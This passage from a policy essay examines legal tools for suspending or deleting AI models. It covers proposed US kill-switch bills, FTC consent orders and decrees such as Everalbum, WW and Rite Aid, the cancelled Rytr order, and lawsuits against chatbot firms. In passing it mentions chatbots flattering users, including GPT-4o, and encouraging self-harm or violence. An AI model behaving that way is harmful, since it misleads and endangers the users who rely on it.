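By 29 September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the next Congress begins, will have to be reintroduced.

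In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers. Its threshold is almost the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade the judge to do so. Evaluators from a government register could assess AI companies and be paid by them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

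The News International pointed out that the threshold is high and that the bill would regulate Anthropic, the company that wrote it. Anthropic also had a recent reason to want a judge involved. Its interest in the outcome is a good reason to check the details for anything that makes a suspension harder than necessary, but doesn't make the idea wrong, since a less interested party could also have concluded from the events of June that a judge should be involved.

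| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Government, details undecided | Federal judge |
| Trigger | An incident, such as 10 deaths or loss of control | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A model the government considers unsafe | Almost the same as the FRONTIER Act |
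| Expiry of the order | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Undecided | Not public |
| Maximum daily penalty | $20 million | $10 million, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations | Undecided | Not public |
| Latest known status | Introduced in July | In committee in September | Talks stalled in September | Circulating in October |

### A minister's order or a judge's

Requiring a judge to approve an order in advance protects companies against an official who acts out of spite. This is a realistic concern, because in August 2026 a court ruled against the Pentagon for retaliating against Anthropic, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

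Courts can also be slow, as they were in that case. Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments* reports that Anthropic won a preliminary victory on 26 March, and the August ruling came five months later. An emergency request would be much quicker, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, sometimes before hearing the other side. But a judge may hesitate over disputed technical evidence, and even a two-day delay matters if someone is using the model to attack a hospital.

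A simple comparison gives a sense of the trade-off. The expected cost of each procedure is:

waiting for a judge = chance the danger is real × daily harm × days of waiting

acting first = chance the alarm is false × daily cost of the shutdown × days until someone reverses it

Suppose the danger is as likely to be real as not, a judge needs two days to rule, and a mistaken order lasts 18 days, as the June controls did. Acting before the judge rules is then better only if the daily harm is more than nine times the daily cost of a shutdown. If a judge reviewed the order within two days of its start, acting first would be better as soon as the harm exceeded the cost. The exact ratio means little, because the comparison assumes that the judge is always right and that deaths and lost business can be measured on the same scale, but the comparison does show how much a quick review improves an emergency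 power.

It also suggests that a high threshold and advance approval by a judge are a poor combination. If the law only covers dangers that could kill more than 50 people, each day spent waiting for approval could do enormous harm. Advance approval makes more sense for lesser harms, where a few days' wait does less damage and a mistaken shutdown is relatively more harmful. An official could still exaggerate a danger to meet a high threshold, so the review has to come soon after the order.

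The FRONTIER Act could achieve this by making a provisional order lapse after perhaps five days unless a judge extended it. The Secretary could still act immediately. The judge would decide only whether the evidence justified keeping the model offline until the hearing, not whether the model was safe.

None of these US proposals would do much about the harms that have led to most real withdrawals. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's sexualised images harmed people individually, while the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require mass casualties or enormous losses. Even a chatbot that encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves might fall outside the FRONTIER Act, because no single incident would have injured more than 50 of them. The EU's Article 79 has no such minimum, so a national authority could act on a much smaller harm if the system also broke a rule now in force.

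## Consent decrees and settlement orders

The bills in Congress would let an official or a judge impose an order on an AI company. US regulators more often negotiate a settlement, in which the company accepts duties that can last for decades. A settlement entered by a court is a *consent decree*, and one issued by an agency is a *consent order*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has used both to make companies delete AI models or stop using them.

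### How a settlement becomes an order

The FTC's case against Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever, followed the usual steps for an agency order. Staff investigated, drafted a complaint and negotiated terms. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations and gave up its right to challenge the order in court. The commissioners accepted the agreement, published it for 30 days of public comment and made it final.

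Everalbum's order lasts 20 years, and the term starts again if the government sues over a breach. The company had to send a sworn compliance report after one year. It must create certain records for ten years and answer the FTC's written requests within ten days. FTC staff can interview employees who agree, and can pose as customers to check the company's conduct.

To obtain a consent decree, the government files a complaint in court together with the signed settlement, and a judge decides whether to enter the settlement. This can be quick if nobody objects. On 16 February 2022, both sides in a case against the weight-loss company WW asked the court to enter their agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order*, 2022), and the judge approved it 15 days later.

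Violating a consent decree is contempt of court. If a company violates an FTC order, the government can sue for civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. A company that kept a model for 100 days after the deadline for deleting it could owe over $5 million. In the largest such case, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated a 2012 FTC order.

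Only a judge can change or cancel a consent decree before it expires, but the FTC can reopen its own orders if it decides that the public interest requires it.

### Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid

In February 2017, Ever began using face recognition to group photos by the people in them. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the feature was on by default, and until April 2019 users outside three US states and the European Union could not turn it off. Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum extracted millions of face images from users' photos, combined them with public datasets and used them to develop its own face recognition technology. It sold some of this technology to businesses under the name Paravision. It also told users that closing an account would delete their photos, but kept the photos until at least October 2019.

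The FTC's order of 7 May 2021 gave Everalbum 90 days to delete every model it had developed "in whole or in part" using faces from the app, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. Everalbum paid no fine. The FTC (2021) told a privacy group that the law did not allow it to seek civil penalties for a first offence of this kind.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, ran Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. From 2014 to 2019, hundreds of users signed up as teenagers and later entered a birth date that showed they were under 13. The FTC alleged that Kurbo let them keep using the app without a parent's permission until FTC staff contacted the company, which the law firm Alston & Bird (2022) dates to 2019. The company then revised the sign-up process, but the FTC still found problems with it.

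The court order of March 2022 included a $1.5 million penalty, which the children's privacy law allows even for a first offence. WW had 30 days to destroy data it had collected without parental consent and 90 days to destroy any models built with children's data, again with a sworn statement (the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information*, 2022). This was the first children's privacy case in which the FTC required a company to destroy models (Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*).

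The third case concerned harm from a model's mistakes. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. False alerts were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. The FTC also accused Rite Aid of failing to test the system's accuracy before using it or to track its mistakes afterwards.

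Reuters published an investigation of Rite Aid's facial recognition system in 2020. That year the FTC began examining whether Rite Aid was complying with a 2010 order on data security, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023). The FTC sued Rite Aid on 19 December 2023 and filed a settlement with the complaint. A judge entered the settlement on 26 February 2024, and the agency updated its 2010 order on 5 March, as the FTC's *Decision* records. Rite Aid was then subject to both a court decree and an agency order.

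The decree banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The company had 60 days to identify outside parties that had received the images and tell them to delete their copies (HIPAA Journal). Its chief executive had to certify compliance every year. The FTC had accused Rite Aid of breaking an existing order, but the company paid no fine, possibly because it was going through bankruptcy.

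| | Everalbum | WW and Kurbo | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of order | Agency order | Court decree | Court decree and updated agency order |
| Main conduct | February 2017 to October 2019 | 2014 to 2019 | 2012 to 2020 |
| Date of the order | 7 May 2021 | 3 March 2022 | 26 February 2024 |
| Deadline for deletion | Models by 5 August 2021 | Models by 1 June 2022 | 60 days to instruct outside parties |
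| Proof of compliance | Sworn statement, report after a year | Sworn statement | Yearly certificate from the chief executive |
| First conduct to order | 4 years 3 months | 7 to 8 years | 11 to 12 years |

These delays are much longer than a rollback takes, and most of that time passed before the FTC got involved. After that, WW's order took another two to three years and Rite Aid's took three to four.

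Companies had generally stopped the worst conduct before the orders were issued. Everalbum closed its app in September 2020. WW cut off the younger users after a call from FTC staff, and Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition more than three years before a judge banned the company from using it. Investigations and press coverage probably prevented more harm than the deletion deadlines did.

### Duties that outlast a version

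Everalbum's settlement order requires the company and its successors, for 20 years, to get users' express consent before training any face recognition model on their faces, whatever the product is called. These duties still applied after the company changed its name to Paravision four months later. By contrast, when OpenAI rolled back its flattering version of GPT-4o, only its own promises stopped it from releasing another.

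A similar order for a chatbot company could require it to test every new version for flattery and pay a penalty if it released one untested. The order would cover system prompts and settings as well as weights, since it would bind the company's conduct. But a court can impose such an order only if the company agrees to the terms or loses the case, and a company with a good defence may avoid both for years.

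An order also stops mattering once the company it binds goes out of business. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years left on the ban.

A decree against the medical company Philips Respironics had a more immediate effect because it stopped sales. Philips began recalling breathing machines in June 2021 because foam inside them could break down and patients might inhale particles or harmful chemicals. In April 2024, a federal court entered a consent decree that the company had negotiated with the US government. The decree barred Philips from selling new sleep therapy machines in the United States until it met requirements that included working with independent experts and getting FDA approval.

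The decree let Philips keep servicing machines that patients already had and supplying parts and accessories. This protected people who could not easily switch to another product, and O'Brien and colleagues recommended similar protection for customers who depend on an AI model. The decree also made the company's plan to repair, replace or refund recalled machines enforceable in court, which is not the case in an ordinary voluntary recall.

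The Philips decree would be a good template for returning a harmful AI version to the market. The company makes the repairs, outside experts check them, and an agency decides whether sales can resume. The decree's main weakness is that it took nearly three years to reach, so a regulator would still need a faster way to stop sales.

### The reversal of the Rytr order

Rytr sold an AI writing service that could write customer reviews, among other things. In September 2024 the FTC published a complaint alleging that the tool helped people deceive consumers and that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews or testimonials. The FTC approved the order on 16 December 2024, over the dissents of two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak.

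Donald Trump took office the next month and made Ferguson chairman. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the agency cancelled the Rytr order, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The order had lasted 371 days, and its cancellation was the FTC's first action under the plan (Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*).

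The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argued that the original complaint did not describe a violation. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr's tool, or that Rytr knew of one. The tool also had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. The order quoted Ferguson's dissent, which argued that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers.

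That is a serious legal argument, and a court might have accepted it in 2024. A tool that writes thousands of detailed reviews on request makes fraud much easier than a pencil does, but the FTC had not shown that fraud had resulted. Still, the cancellation followed changes in White House policy and the FTC's membership, and did not rest on new evidence about Rytr. Because Rytr consented, the agency could skip the usual 30 days for a reply, and no judge had to approve the cancellation.

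The FTC cannot cancel the WW and Rite Aid decrees in the same way, because a court issued them. A regulator that wants its terms to remain in force after an election therefore has a good reason to choose a decree, even though a judge must first approve it.

The agency continued to bring AI cases in 2026, but its priorities changed. In August it finalised false-advertising orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which paid a total of $930,000 to settle claims that they had lied about an AI marketing service (FTC (2026)). In July the FTC had proposed a policy that warned companies against altering their models' outputs to comply with certain state AI laws, because this could deceive consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A company that adds a safeguard required by a state could therefore face a federal case.

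The FTC is still interested in the largest developers. In October, after a series of AI safety incidents, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking for marketing materials and internal documents (International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). If these cases take as long as WW's and Rite Aid's did after the FTC got involved, any orders would come between late 2028 and late 2030. The models will probably be long retired by then, and a new president will take office in January 2029.

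### Settlements with chatbot companies

People who suffer harm can also sue a chatbot company directly. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide eight months earlier, after forming an intense attachment to one of Character.AI's chatbots. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counted five wrongful-death cases that AI companion companies had settled.

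The January court filings did not disclose the terms of the settlement. The families may have received money and avoided a trial, but other users cannot check whether the company has to change anything. A private settlement becomes a consent decree only if a court enters it as one. Otherwise, usually only the families can enforce the company's promises.

The lawsuit may have done more than the settlement to change the product. Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, about 21 months after the boy's death and about two months before the company settled. It was also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the lawsuit was probably one of several causes.

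More such cases are likely. As Mills noted, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, lets people who are harmed sue without waiting for a regulator. Private lawsuits could therefore continue even when the FTC's leaders have other priorities.

State attorneys general can ask for broader changes than most families do. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The state accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence. If the two sides settle, a court could turn some of these demands into public obligations that also cover OpenAI's later models.

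### Is deleting a model proportionate?

Before 2021, FTC orders let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the underlying data, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). The Everalbum settlement seems to have been the first to require the deletion of intellectual property developed with such data (Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021).

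Supporters compare model deletion to taking back money gained by fraud, as Rebecca Slaughter did when she was the FTC's acting chair. A model gets its abilities from its training data, as Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explained, so a company that deletes only the data keeps much of what it gained. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", in a statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum. The argument was especially strong in that case because the FTC could not fine Everalbum, which would have lost very little without the deletion.

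The phrase "in whole or in part" is harder to defend. In August 2019 Everalbum built its last dataset using only the photos of users who had switched on face recognition or agreed to it in a pop-up. The order still required the company to delete the resulting model. This had some justification, because the pop-up mentioned only albums of "you and your friends" and not a product for businesses. But these users had been misled much less than those who had no choice, and the order treated both groups' data the same way.

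The problem grows with the size of the model. Suppose a company spends $100 million training a general-purpose model, and 0.1% of the data was illegally obtained. If all the data were equally valuable, that share of the model would be worth $100,000, but deleting the whole model would cost the company a thousand times as much. Customers who had done nothing wrong would also lose access to the model.

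However, taking back only the $100,000 would be too lenient. If regulators caught one company in ten, a company would gain $100,000 each time it took the data and lose an average of $10,000. A penalty would have to be at least ten times the gain to discourage companies from taking the data, which is still far less than the cost of the whole model. For a large model with a little bad data, a heavy fine and a deadline for retraining without the data seem fairer than immediate deletion. Deletion is reasonable for a small model built mostly on such data, because the company can train another fairly cheaply. Paravision stayed in business with models that it said it had trained on other images.

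Deletion is also a poor remedy for many of the harms that lead to rollbacks. The FTC objected to Everalbum's models because the company had used photos it should not have used, not because the models made mistakes. A model trained on legal data can still encourage a delusion or miss a tumour. The Rite Aid decree is a better precedent for such cases because it dealt with what the system did to people. It also requires the company to stop using any similar biometric system if it cannot control the risks.

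### Can anyone verify a deletion?

The public evidence that Everalbum deleted its models comes mostly from the company's own statements. It said in May 2021 that it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The FTC promised to publish the company's compliance report after the World Privacy Forum asked it to. In that report, dated 5 May 2022, Paravision wrote only one sentence about the deletion, stating that it had sent the FTC the required written statements on time. It added that the technology it was then selling had not used any data from Ever.

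A sworn statement provides some assurance, because an executive who lies in one risks prosecution and any engineer who knows about a hidden copy could report it. But a model can fit on a portable drive, and no inspection can prove that nobody has kept a copy. The Everalbum order also let the company keep material it needed for other legal proceedings, provided it told the FTC.

Copies held outside the company are even harder to recall. Everalbum had submitted one version of its model to a government laboratory for accuracy tests and used another to build services for business customers. Its order did not require it to contact the laboratory or the customers, whereas Rite Aid had to tell outside parties to delete what they had received.

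The FTC could ask for better evidence without searching every drive. An independent auditor could compare the company's training records with the models it sells, and check that no later model started from the deleted weights. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on particular images, so an auditor could also test the models on sale with a sample of the forbidden photos. These checks would not find a copy that the company never used, but they would make it much riskier to keep selling one. The Rite Aid order already requires independent assessments of the company's data security, so the FTC has a precedent for making a company pay for outside checks.
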